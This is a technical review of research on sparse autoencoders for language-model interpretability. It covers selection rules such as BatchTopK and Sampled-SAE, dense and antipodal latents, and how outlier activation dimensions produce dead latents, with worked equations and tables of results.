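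$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 10^2} \approx 7.1, \qquad \sqrt{0.05 \times 100^2} \approx 22.4$$

The plain average would not favour the steady latent either, since it is 5 for both.

In general, a latent that fires with strength $a$ on a share $f$ of tokens has a root-mean-square activation of $a\sqrt{f}$. A rare latent therefore outranks a frequent one if

$$\frac{a_{\text{rare}}}{a_{\text{frequent}}} > \sqrt{\frac{f_{\text{frequent}}}{f_{\text{rare}}}}$$

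Under the L2 norm, a latent that fires a tenth as often as another needs to be only about 3.2 times as strong to match its score. BatchTopK requires no such margin, because it compares single activations and keeps the stronger one. A latent that fires on one token in a batch of 4,096 would have to be about 29 times as strong to match one that fires on 20% of them. The L2 norm therefore favours frequent latents more than BatchTopK does, but not enough to reverse the outcome in Oozeer and colleagues' illustration. In their artificial data, too, a latent for a rare, strong feature would still outrank one for a frequent, weak feature.

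In the four-token example, the L2 norm makes the crowding out worse. The norms are 9 for S1, 8 for S2, 5.9 for M and 2.5 for R. With $k = 1$ and $\ell = 2$, the pool contains S1 and S2 but excludes M, the only latent active on every token. S1 and S2 have only two positive scores between them, so two of the four places go unused. The squared error is 41.1, compared with 22.5 for BatchTopK. Raising $\ell$ to 3 adds M to the pool and gives the same result as BatchTopK.

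The second score is the squared L2 norm. Squaring positive numbers does not change their order, so this score admits the same latents as the L2 norm. One of the results tables seems to call it "leverage", the name of a related measure that would rank latents differently because it discounts those whose activations duplicate others'. But the table's probing accuracies and reconstruction error for "leverage" match those for the L2 norm to the last digit, as they should if the two rankings are the same.

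The third score, entropy, measures how evenly a latent's activation is spread over the batch. With $q_{t,i}$ as the share of latent $i$'s total activation that falls on token $t$,

$$s_i = -\sum_{t=1}^{B} q_{t,i} \ln q_{t,i}$$

The entropy is zero for a latent that fires on one token and reaches its maximum, $\ln B$, for a latent that fires equally on all $B$ tokens. Oozeer and colleagues say that the score rewards specialised latents, but admitting the latents with the highest entropy favours those that fire more evenly across tokens. In the four-token example, M scores almost the maximum of 1.39, while S1, S2 and R all score zero.

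Entropy could therefore protect steady latents from rare, strong ones. But it does not depend on strength, because doubling all of a latent's activations leaves the shares unchanged. A latent with tiny, even activations would outrank one that explains much of the variance. If the pool in the four-token example contained only M, the squared error would be 151.25, nearly seven times BatchTopK's.

The last option, uniform, fills the pool at random. It is a useful control because it separates the effect of having a small pool from the effect of choosing its members well. Oozeer and colleagues say they found no strong justification for any particular score.

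### Probing results on Pythia-160M

Oozeer and colleagues trained their SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M, a small open language model whose activation vectors are 768 numbers long. They took the activations after layer 6, using text from the Pile, a large collection that includes web pages, scientific articles and computer code.

The Sampled-SAE paper gives the training data as 25 million tokens, but it also lists 50,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 205 million. Either the SAEs saw each token about eight times or one of the figures is wrong. For comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained the SAEs in their benchmark on 500 million tokens and found that many scores were close to their final level after 50 million, though still rising slowly. With only 25 million different tokens, a latent for something that occurs once in a million tokens would have 25 examples to learn from.

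The table below gives the FVU and sparse probing accuracy. The original labels its rows "Dataset 1", "2", "5" and "10", but these must be the numbers of latents in the probe, because the table appears under the heading of k-sparse probing and accuracy rises with the number in almost every case.

| Selection | FVU | 1 latent | 2 latents | 5 latents | 10 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.025 | 0.676 | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.876 |
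| L2 norm, $\ell = 5$ | 0.047 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Squared L2 norm, $\ell = 5$ | 0.047 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.851 | 0.856 |
| Uniform, $\ell = 4$ | 0.138 | 0.688 | 0.721 | 0.780 | 0.829 |
| Entropy, $\ell = 3$ | 0.308 | 0.682 | 0.728 | 0.787 | 0.818 |

With one or five latents, Sampled-SAE with the L2 norm does much better than BatchTopK. It does equally well with two and worse with ten. The random pool does about as well as BatchTopK with one latent but worse with more. So a small pool alone does not explain the advantage of the L2 norm, which seems to depend on admitting latents with high total activation. This is quite different from the original idea of keeping strong latents from displacing moderate ones.

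The gaps of 0.068 with one latent and 0.049 with five are larger than the smallest differences that Chanin considers reliable (0.035 and 0.012). Oozeer and colleagues tried twelve values of $\ell$, so picking the best one could have raised Sampled-SAE's score. In Chanin's reruns, the one-latent score had a standard deviation of 0.009. The highest of twelve equally good SAEs would beat their average by about 1.6 standard deviations, or 0.015, which is too little to explain the one-latent gap of 0.068.

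These figures also leave out noise from training. Chanin trained four variants of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds for each. In one-latent probing, each seed gave a different winner. The one-latent and ten-latent rankings were even negatively correlated (–0.4), which resembles the reversal between Sampled-SAE and BatchTopK. However, those four SAEs were very similar, and the benchmark's measures agreed better when the SAEs differed more. Sampled-SAE and BatchTopK differ by nearly a factor of two in FVU, so the comparison between them may be more stable. Repeating it with several seeds would settle this, as would using the larger version of the probing test that Chanin recommends, which covers 113 data sets instead of five.

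Even if the gain is real, the test method may explain part of it. Karvonen and colleagues cut each passage to 128 tokens and average each latent's activation over the passage before training the probe. A latent that fires on 20% of tokens is active about 26 times in a typical passage, so its average can vary smoothly from one passage to another. A latent that fires on 0.09% of tokens, spread evenly, would be inactive in 89% of passages. Latents for a particular topic do cluster in passages about that topic, which narrows the difference. Still, a probe limited to one latent is likely to do better with one that is active in most passages, whether or not that latent has a clear meaning. This advantage should shrink as the probe combines more latents, and with ten it had disappeared.

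The choice of model also limits what the scores can show. Karvonen and colleagues found that tests based on known concepts, including sparse probing and absorption, gave substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M and the larger Gemma 2 2B. They think Pythia-160M represents these concepts too weakly, and based their main comparisons on Gemma. They also recommend comparing designs across a range of budgets, because many scores depend heavily on the number of active latents. Oozeer and colleagues used a single budget, and acknowledge that testing one layer of one model limits how far their results generalise.

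High probing accuracy does not establish that an SAE has found the model's features, either. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with the decoder directions frozen at their random starting values. A BatchTopK SAE trained this way, with an average of 225 active latents, scored 0.70 in one-latent probing, the same as a fully trained one. Their explanation is that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

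### Reconstruction, absorption and interpretability

The gain in probing comes with worse reconstruction. The L2 norm leaves 4.7% of the variance unexplained at $\ell = 5$, nearly twice as much as BatchTopK, and entropy leaves 30.8%. This loss is expected, because BatchTopK already picks the activations that reduce the squared error most when directions do not overlap, and the pool only narrows the choice. Oozeer and colleagues accept this as a trade-off and note that no single value of $\ell$ was best on every measure.

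They also report less absorption, in which a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. A small pool could produce this result by itself. At $\ell = 5$, only 300 latents are available to a whole batch, and a latent for one uncommon word would rarely score high enough over 4,096 tokens to be included. The general latent would then lose fewer cases, but the SAE would also have fewer specific latents. The number of active latents is another possible cause, because Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption falls as this number rises. If Sampled-SAE uses only a threshold after training and more than 60 latents pass it on average, that alone could lower its absorption score.

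The automated interpretability scores favour BatchTopK:

| Selection | Interpretability score |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.887 |
| L2 norm, $\ell = 100$ | 0.868 |
| Squared L2 norm, $\ell = 100$ | 0.864 |
| Uniform, $\ell = 100$ | 0.839 |
| Entropy, $\ell = 100$ | 0.821 |

The gap between BatchTopK and the L2 norm is 0.019, just above the 0.016 that Chanin considers reliable for a single comparison. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between a fully trained BatchTopK SAE (0.90) and one whose decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting values (0.88). A gap of this size might therefore be weak evidence of how well either SAE has learned the model's features.

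These scores are for $\ell = 100$, where pooled latents fire on about 1% of a batch, while the best probing results are for $\ell = 5$, where they fire on about 20%. Because the two sets of results come from different SAEs, they do not show whether the dense latents that did well in probing are easy to interpret, and the claim about the lottery depends on that.

The scoring method can also be generous. In the version by Karvonen and colleagues, ten of the fourteen test passages for each latent are random, so a language model that always predicted "not active" would usually score about 0.71. One BatchTopK latent with a perfect score responds to legal terminology, hormone-like compounds called prostaglandins, and sociodemographic factors, and Oozeer and colleagues cite it as a possible case of a latent that combines unrelated concepts. A description that lists all three subjects is enough to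 predict where the latent fires, so it can score well without having a single meaning.

Oozeer and colleagues conclude that choosing latents by their distribution over the batch improves interpretability. But their scores support the more cautious statement in their limitations section, that they found no evidence that the denser latents are more interpretable. They also say there that they relied mainly on automated scoring, despite its known weaknesses.

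### Whether the latents are new, and whether they are stable

Oozeer and colleagues argue that a better selection rule finds latents that a BatchTopK SAE does not contain, as it should if BatchTopK misses informative ones. For each of the four scores, they took five interpretable latents, listed each one's best match in the BatchTopK SAE, and measured the pair's similarity in decoder direction and in description. All the similarities were below 0.15. For example, one latent responds to "Let" and "Suppose" in mathematical text, while its listed match responds to the word "immunohistochemical".

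However, all twenty listed matches come from the ten BatchTopK latents in the paper's table of top interpretability scores, so the search seems to have covered only those ten out of 65,536. The low similarities show that the two SAEs have different top latents, but a close match for "Let" and "Suppose" could well exist elsewhere in the BatchTopK dictionary.

A comparison of whole dictionaries points the other way. It uses the mean maximum cosine similarity (MMCS), which finds the closest direction in a second SAE for each latent in the first, then averages the results:

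$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Between BatchTopK and each version of Sampled-SAE, this similarity was about 0.72, so most latents had a fairly close counterpart. Some of that similarity may come from initialization. Korznikov and colleagues found that SAE decoder directions tend to stay near their random starting values, so two SAEs that start from the same values will have similar directions even if they learn different things. If each direction kept a similarity of 0.85 to a shared starting point and otherwise moved independently, the similarity between the two SAEs would be $0.85^2 \approx 0.72$.

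Comparing SAEs with different random seeds avoids this problem. Here Oozeer and colleagues found much lower agreement:

| Selection | MMCS between seeds |
|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.277 |
| L2 norm | 0.179 |
| Squared L2 norm | 0.176 |
| Entropy | 0.176 |
| Uniform | 0.157 |

Two random dictionaries of this size would score about 0.155 rather than zero. The cosine between two random directions in 768 dimensions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$, and the largest of 65,536 such cosines is typically about 4.3 standard deviations above zero.

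The random pool scores at that level, and the L2 norm scores only slightly above it. The L2 norm's score is what we would get if 3% of latents had a perfect match in the other SAE and the rest matched only by chance. The corresponding figure for BatchTopK is 14%. We would expect scores this low if the pool kept admitting the same few latents and left most of the dictionary with little training, though the scores alone aren't enough to confirm this. They are also hard to reconcile with Oozeer and colleagues' statement that their method makes better use of the dictionary.

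### An artificial test of the lottery

Nobody knows which features a selection rule has missed on real activations, so Oozeer and colleagues also ran both methods on their artificial data. The strengths below are averages over the samples in which a feature is present.

| Kind of feature | Number of features | Average strength |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and strong | 265 | 0.80 |
| Frequent and strong | 237 | 0.80 |
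| Rare and weak | 288 | 0.16 |
| Frequent and weak | 234 | 0.16 |

The largest overlap between any two feature directions was 0.083, so interference should be small. If the lottery is real, a BatchTopK SAE should recover the rare, strong features and miss many of the frequent, weak ones, and Sampled-SAE should narrow this difference in recovery.

Oozeer and colleagues reported only the training loss and the share of variance explained, not how many features of each kind the SAEs recovered. The test therefore provides no evidence that BatchTopK misses frequent, weak features. BatchTopK explained about 99% of the variance, while Sampled-SAE, the proposed remedy, trained badly and did worse on both measures. They acknowledge that they have neither proved that Sampled-SAE approximates features better nor constructed a case in which BatchTopK fails.

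Some details of the set-up are also uncertain. Features present in 2% and 20% of samples would give about 105 active features per sample, but the reported average is 61.5. A budget of 60 would be nearly enough for 61.5 features but far too small for 105, so it is unclear how much the features competed. Training used 10,000 samples and otherwise the same settings as the Pythia-160M experiments. If those settings included the dictionary size, the SAE had more latents than samples and could have reached a low error partly by memorising the training data.

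Explaining 99% of the variance would not show that BatchTopK had found the features. Korznikov and colleagues tested this with 3,200 artificial features in 100 dimensions. They gave each SAE 3,200 latents and a budget of 20, the true average number of active features. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's decoder direction was above 0.8. When all features were equally frequent, BatchTopK explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on each sample, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

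They then varied the frequencies widely, from about 6% of samples down to three in a million. BatchTopK explained 71% of the variance and recovered between 7% and 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. TopK recovered 43%. Both missed the rare features, which is the reverse of what the activation lottery predicts. However, all the features had similar strengths, so the test could not show whether a rare feature is more likely to be recovered when it is also very strong.

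SynthSAEBench, an artificial benchmark by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, could fill this gap. It includes correlations and hierarchies that the simpler tests leave out. It also matches each latent to its closest true feature and measures how often the latent fires when that feature is present and when it is absent. Breaking these rates down by frequency and strength, for both BatchTopK and Sampled-SAE, would give the comparison that Oozeer and colleagues set up but did not report.

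## Latents that fire on a large share of tokens

The activation lottery does harm only if the latents that lose places are worth having. Oozeer and colleagues suspect that latents that fire often at moderate strength are worth having and lose places. Two months earlier, Sun and colleagues had studied frequently firing latents in detail and found that they reflect something real in the model's activations, but their results also show that SAEs which select by score already produce many of these latents.

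### How many latents are dense

Sun and colleagues mostly used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B. They examined the SAEs with 16,384 latents, which use JumpReLU thresholds, at every layer of the model. For experiments that required new SAEs, they trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens of web text.

They give no total for dense latents (those active on more than 10% of tokens), but two of their figures allow an estimate for layer 25, the model's last. One kind of latent has 21 dense members, which make up 20% of all dense latents. Another kind makes up 0.4% of the dictionary. Three quarters of its members are dense, and these account for 40% of all dense latents:

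$$\frac{21}{0.20} = 105, \qquad \frac{0.004 \times 16{,}384 \times 0.75}{0.40} \approx 123$$

So layer 25 has between 105 and 125 dense latents, less than 1% of the dictionary. Most layers probably have fewer, because dense latents become more common in the last two layers.

Selecting latents by score does not seem to suppress those that fire frequently. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, compared TopK with two designs that don't fix the number of active latents: the standard SAE, which penalizes the sum of activations, and the Gated SAE, which determines whether a latent fires separately from how strongly it fires.

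| Design | Average active latents | Latents active on over 1% of tokens | Latents active on over 0.1% of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 50 | 261 | 8,076 |
| TopK | 20 | 54 | 2,855 |
| Gated | 37 | 8 | 4,998 |
| Standard | 38 | 13 | 360 |

With 20 active latents per token, TopK had several times as many latents firing on more than 1% of tokens as the other two designs, even though they had nearly twice as many active per token. This fits poorly with the lottery claim but doesn't refute it. Neither study tested BatchTopK, and both counted only latents that fired, so a frequent but weak feature could still be missing from all of these SAEs.

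### Two latents for one line

Many dense latents come in antipodal pairs, meaning two latents that point in opposite directions along the same line. Sun and colleagues measured this with a score for each latent:

$$s_i = \max_{j \ne i}\,\bigl[\cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\bigr]$$

Here $e_i$ and $d_i$ are the encoder and decoder directions of latent $i$. If another latent's encoder and decoder directions are both opposite to these, each cosine is $-1$ and the score is 1. Two identical latents would also score 1, but Sun and colleagues checked that the high scores came from opposite pairs. Most dense latents scored above 0.9, especially those active on more than 30% of tokens. The same pattern appeared in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

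The pairs arise because a latent's activation cannot be negative, so one latent can cover only half the range of a quantity that varies in both directions around its average. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, worked out when a second latent is worthwhile for an SAE that reconstructs a single quantity under a small penalty on the sum of activations. In this setting, the best offset $b$ is the median of the data. If the quantity is at its lowest value on more than half of the inputs, that value is the median, all other values lie above it, and one latent is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the best solution has two opposite latents, each active on at most half of the inputs.

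Dorrell considers this limit consistent with the dense latents in Gemma 2, which he describes as firing on 10% to 50% of tokens. The limit may not be strict in practice. The proof doesn't cover TopK or data with many dimensions, and Sun and colleagues mention earlier reports of latents that fire on more than 50% of tokens.

An SAE can avoid pairs by allowing negative activations. *AbsTopK* (2025) keeps the scores with the largest absolute values, so one latent can represent both ends of a line. Dorrell notes that the pairs disappear under this kind of rule. This frees a latent in the dictionary but doesn't reduce the number of active latents each token needs, because the two members of a pair are not active on the same token.

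### Removing the dense directions and retraining

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense latents are a by-product of training. They took an SAE trained on layer 25, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from every activation vector, and trained a new SAE on what was left. As a control, they trained another SAE after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents. They ran the experiment with SAEs of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

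Almost no dense latents formed once the dense subspace was removed, while the control SAE still had many. The number of dense latents also settled within the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training. Both results suggest that dense latents come from the activations themselves.

The control removes the same number of latents but probably less of the activation, since dense latents tend to carry more of it. The experiment therefore links density to certain directions, but it doesn't show that the model uses each direction for one meaningful purpose. Some dense latents point almost the same way as the SAE's offset, and a large average activation can produce latents that are always on but represent no feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features.

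An earlier workshop paper by Sun and others, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that SAEs with different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but divide it into different latents. This makes sense because sparsity does little to favor one set of directions over another when all of them are active much of the time. A single dense latent may therefore be an arbitrary mixture of two or more real features.

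### What the dense latents respond to

Sun and colleagues sorted dense latents into six kinds.

| Kind | What the latents track | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text | A layer 5 latent active at the beginnings of sentences |
| Context-binding | The current subject of one particular text | A layer 12 pair that switches between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer |
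| Nullspace | Parts of the activation with little direct effect on which token comes next | A layer 25 pair that follows how uncertain the model's prediction is |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | A layer 25 latent that affects tokens starting with R |
| Meaningful-word | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | A layer 2 latent active on words of these types |
| Principal component | The direction in which activations vary most | A layer 12 pair lying close to that direction |

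In a different text, the casino pair of context-binding latents switched between healthcare and a press conference. To test whether such pairs affect what the model writes, Sun and colleagues had it continue a passage, then pushed its activations towards each latent in turn. Another language model judged which latent's phrases from earlier in the passage each continuation resembled. For the best pairs, more than three quarters of the changes in judgement went in the intended direction. When given phrases from other texts instead, the judge rated 53% to 80% of cases unclear, compared with 2% to 5% for phrases from the same passage. These latents may mark whatever the text is currently about, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe. If they do mark the current topic, a fixed label would be wrong in most texts.

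Only some of the nullspace latents showed evidence of a function. Removing the direction of the layer 25 pair lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. The effect shrank when Sun and colleagues froze the step that rescales activations before the output, so the model probably uses this direction to adjust its confidence. Other nullspace latents had almost no effect. The principal-component group was small. The full study found that only one pair reconstructed most of the first principal component, the direction in which activations vary most, and that the rest mostly lay in other directions. Another workshop paper, *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, had linked dense latents to the main directions of variation.

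The kinds of dense latents change with depth. Latents for word type and for position in a sentence or paragraph appear mainly in early layers, context-binding latents in middle layers, and alphabet latents are dense only at the end of the model. The share of latents that are dense is steady from layer 5 to layer 23. Layers 0 to 4 share one dense subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers have a third.

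More than half of the dense latents remain unexplained, and the tests for the others are fairly lenient. For example, a latent counts as a position latent if its rank correlation with the distance from a boundary reaches just 0.4, which accounts for 16% of the variation in ranks. In layer 25, nullspace and alphabet latents make up about 60% of the dense latents, so the unexplained share must be higher in some other layers.

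### Are frequent latents more informative?

Latents that have a function in the model may still be of little use to a person who reads them. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran automated interpretability scoring on JumpReLU latents and found that those that fired more often scored lower at every level of sparsity. This is the opposite of the assumption behind the lottery claim, but automated scoring is poorly suited to latents that track position or whose meaning depends on the text.

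The budget also seems to matter. Anthropic found dozens of latents active on more than 10% of tokens in a TopK SAE with $k = 100$, and most seemed uninterpretable. With $k = 20$, the densest latents did not seem to be a problem. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson found plausible meanings for six of the ten densest latents in a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million latents. Many concerned punctuation or grammar, such as commas and line breaks. This result may not carry over to SAEs, because a transcoder predicts the output of a model's layers instead of reconstructing an activation vector, and these latents did not form antipodal pairs.

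### What dense latents cost

A group of dense latents uses as many places per token as the sum of its firing frequencies. Twenty latents that are each active on 60% of tokens use

$$20 \times 0.6 = 12$$

places. With a budget of 32, that leaves 20 places for the rest of the dictionary. In an SAE with 32,768 latents, the average frequency of the others falls from about 0.10% to 0.06%.

Antipodal pairs use fewer places than this. If the two latents in a pair are never active together, their frequencies add up to at most 1, so they can't each fire on 60% of tokens. Ten such pairs use at most 10 places per token, however the activity is divided within each pair.

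In the SAE for layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, 105 dense latents each fire on at least 10% of tokens, so together they use an average of at least 10.5 places per token. Sun and colleagues list seven dense alphabet latents, which fire on 14% of tokens on average. At that rate, all 21 alphabet latents use an average of about three places per token. The same SAE has narrower latents for tokens that start with "br", "sl" or "cu", each active on 0.6% of tokens, so one dense alphabet latent uses about as many places as 23 of these.

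Dense latents displace rare latents that have weak scores, like R in the four-token example. Suppose that 12 dense latents are active on a token and $k$ is 32. This leaves 20 places, so a rare latent loses its place if it ranks between 21st and 32nd among the other latents. Raising $k$ to 44 would restore the 12 places if the dense latents stayed the same, but they may not. In Anthropic's comparison, raising the budget from 20 to 50 increased the number of latents above 1% nearly fivefold.

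### Whether rare latents actually lose out

Sun and colleagues did not measure this. Their retraining experiment could have provided some evidence, because other latents must fill the places of the dense ones in a TopK SAE if $k$ stays the same. They report that the dense latents vanished, but not whether new rare latents appeared or fewer latents died.

*Features that Make a Difference* (Olmo, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) comes closer, unintentionally, to testing whether dense latents take places from the others. It changes TopK to rank latents partly by how much each one affects the model's predictions. With an average of 32 active latents in both cases, the modified SAE had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens than ordinary TopK did, and its median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens instead of 0.43%. We would expect this if dense latents did take places from the others. But the modified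 SAE also had fewer dead latents (34% instead of 43%), and spreading the same number of activations over more live latents also lowers the typical frequency.

Smith and colleagues tried the reverse and removed dense latents. Their penalty for a JumpReLU SAE charges frequent latents extra, and has the form

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i\left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

where $f_0$ sets the frequency at which the extra charge becomes large. With $f_0 = 0.1$, a latent active on 20% of tokens pays three times the usual charge per firing, while one active on 0.1% pays only 1% more. In SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B, this removed most latents above 10%. Reconstruction was slightly worse for the same average number of active latents, and the rest of the frequency distribution showed no noticeable change.

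Rare latents could still have been losing places, because the effect would be hard to see. If dense latents had used 12 of 60 places, removing them would raise the average frequency of the others by 25%, which is small in a distribution that spans several powers of ten. Smith and colleagues also warn that the penalty may have split each dense latent into several less frequent ones that are just as hard to interpret, in which case these new latents took the freed places.

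With $k$ fixed, favouring dense latents would still leave fewer places for others, and so would the higher density that Oozeer and colleagues report for Sampled-SAE. Sun and colleagues suggest designs that reserve capacity for the dense subspace. If the SAE reconstructed that subspace without using any of the $k$ places, all of them would be available for sparse latents.

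## When a few latents win every selection: outlier dimensions and dead latents

The offset $b$ in an SAE contributes to every reconstruction without using any of the $k$ places. If $b$ equals the average activation, the latents only have to represent how each token differs from that average. Otherwise, some latents also have to represent the average on every token. In some models the average is so large that about $k$ latents take every place on every token, and nearly all the others are dead before training starts.

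Simon and colleagues worked out when this happens, starting from differences in how many latents died across models. They trained TopK SAEs with the same settings on activations from models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. On ESM3, a protein language model, the share ranged from about 20% to 80% depending on the layer. Since the SAEs had the same design, the differences had to come from the activations.

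### A constant part and a varying part

In the layers with many dead latents, a few numbers in the activation vector are large and almost the same on every token. Simon and colleagues call these numbers dimension-level outliers. Suppose one number is about 1,000 on every token, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. This outlier adds about 10 to the score of a latent whose encoder direction has +0.01 in that position, and subtracts about 10 if the latent has -0.01 there. The rest of the vector typically changes either score by only about 1, so the first latent has a positive score on practically every token and the second on none.

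The same split works for any activations. If $\mu$ is the average activation vector and the offset starts at zero, the pre-activation of latent $i$ on input $x$ is

$$p_i = w_i \cdot x = \underbrace{w_i \cdot \mu}_{\text{shift}} + \underbrace{w_i \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{signal}}$$

where $w_i$ is the latent's encoder direction. The shift is the same on every token, and only the signal depends on the input. Simon and colleagues measure which of them dominates with the ratio

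$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension across tokens. With 768 dimensions, the example above has a $\gamma$ of about 36.

Encoder directions start out as random unit vectors. In $d$ dimensions, the shifts of different latents then follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\lVert\mu\rVert/\sqrt{d}$, and a latent's signal typically has standard deviation $\lVert\sigma\rVert/\sqrt{d}$. The standard deviation of the shifts is therefore $\gamma$ times that of a typical signal, whatever the value of $d$, so we can use $\gamma$ to compare AlphaFold3, whose vectors have 384 dimensions, with models whose vectors have 4,096.

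### Two ways to be dead from the start

A latent can have such a negative shift that no input ever lifts its score above zero. Simon and colleagues call this dead-by-ReLU, after the function that sets negative scores to zero. To find how common it is, they ask how large the signal can get. Over $N$ inputs, the largest signal is about $C$ standard deviations, where

$$C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

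and $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. For the 100,000 inputs they used, $C$ is 4.26. It changes slowly, from 3.72 for 10,000 inputs to 4.75 for a million. A latent is dead if its shift is more than $C$ signal standard deviations below zero, which gives

$$P(\text{dead-by-ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Other latents sometimes have positive scores but never one of the $k$ largest, and these are dead-by-TopK. When $\gamma$ is large, the shifts of different latents are so far apart that the signals rarely change their order. The same $k$ latents then win on almost every input, and the score needed to win is roughly the $k$-th largest shift. Among $n$ latents, this is $t_k$ standard deviations above the average shift:

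$$t_k = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right), \qquad P(\text{never selected}) \approx \Phi\!\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

With $k = 64$ and $n = 8{,}192$, only 0.78% of latents can win at once, and $t_k$ is 2.42. For $\gamma = 15$,

$$\Phi\!\left(2.42 - \frac{4.26}{15}\right) = \Phi(2.136) \approx 0.984$$

so about 98% of latents are dead. This total includes the dead-by-ReLU latents, which can't reach the higher bar either. The first formula puts them at 39%, leaving about 60% that have positive scores on some inputs and lose every time.

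| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never selected (total) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 5 | 20% | 94% |
| 15 | 39% | 98.4% |
| 50 | 47% | 99.0% |
| no limit | 50% | 99.2% |

In the last row, 64 latents fire on every input and take all 64 places, which keeps out latents that would respond to something specific. Unlike the winners in the activation lottery, these latents have scores that are always high and hardly depend on the input. BatchTopK would probably not help, because if the same latents have the largest scores on every token, they also fill the pooled list for a whole batch. Simon and colleagues tested TopK, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs, but not BatchTopK.

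The TopK formula is accurate when $\gamma$ is above about 3. At lower values, signals also affect which latents are selected, so the threshold is higher than in the formula. A rough correction is to multiply $t_k$ by $\sqrt{1 + 1/\gamma^2}$. This makes no difference at $\gamma = 15$, but at $\gamma = 1$ it raises the predicted share of dead latents from 3% to 20%.

Both formulas also assume that signals follow a bell curve. In layer 29 of ESM3, the largest signal over 100,000 inputs was typically 8.0 standard deviations, compared with 4.3 for a bell curve, so an occasional extreme input can activate a latent predicted to be dead. As a result, some layers of ESM3 and a related protein model, ESM2-650M, had between 5% and 15% fewer dead-by-ReLU latents than predicted.

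### How well the ratio predicts death

Simon and colleagues first tested the prediction on artificial data, where they could set $\gamma$ directly. Each sample had 50 dimensions and contained 5 of 100 features, plus a constant value in one dimension. As they raised the constant, the number of dead latents rose every time (rank correlation of 1.0). They then kept the constant fixed and changed how much the other values varied. The death rates followed the same curves, so they depend on the ratio, not on the size of the mean alone. The pattern also held for budgets from 5 to 100 and for dictionaries from 10 to 100 times the input dimension.

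They then measured $\gamma$ and the share of dead latents in untrained SAEs for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between the two was 0.89 for dead-by-TopK and 0.82 for dead-by-ReLU, with nothing fitted to the data. Because the SAEs were untrained, these correlations don't show how many latents will be dead after training.

The result depends on how one measures $\gamma$. Simon and colleagues first rescaled every token's activation vector to a common size. Without this step, the correlation in the image model DINOv3-7B was –0.61, the opposite of the expected sign. They had good reason to rescale, though, because multiplying a token's whole vector by a constant multiplies every latent's score by the same amount, so it can't change which latents win. It does change the standard deviations, and a few tokens with very large vectors can make $\gamma$ look much smaller than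 it is.

OSU NLP Group's *Debugging Bird-MAE Activations* describes a separate case that fits the same explanation. In TopK SAEs for a birdsong model, about 80% of latents were dead from the start of training. One of the 1,024 activation dimensions had values between about 2,550 and 4,625, while the others mostly stayed within 10 of zero. The model's normalization steps multiply the large dimension by almost zero, so it has little effect on later layers. Recording activations after one of these steps solved the problem.

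Generic normalization is less effective because it rescales whole tokens, which leaves the outlier dimension as dominant as before. On ESM3, Simon and colleagues found that normalization reduced the share of dead latents to about 20%, but the SAE recovered fewer biological concepts than one without normalization.

### Why some dead latents revive and others do not

The offset $b$ is learned, so training should eventually move it to the mean and remove the shifts. Simon and colleagues tracked this process on artificial data and found that the two kinds of dead latents revive at very different speeds.

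At $\gamma = 20$, the latents that top-$k$ had never selected started firing within about 200,000 training steps. Only selected latents receive a gradient. Their decoder directions have length one, so they need large activations to represent a large mean. These activations grow until the selected latents together reconstruct the mean, then start to fall. This lowers the threshold for selection, and other latents start to fire. Freezing the offset made almost no difference to this process.

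Latents whose scores are always negative can fire only once the offset $b$ has moved close enough to $\mu$ to cancel most of their negative shift. When Simon and colleagues froze $b$, these latents stayed dead permanently. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, $b$ covered about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. With $\gamma$ at about 20, it covered 90% after 2 million steps. With $\gamma$ at 30 or above, it covered only 50% to 70% after 2 million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

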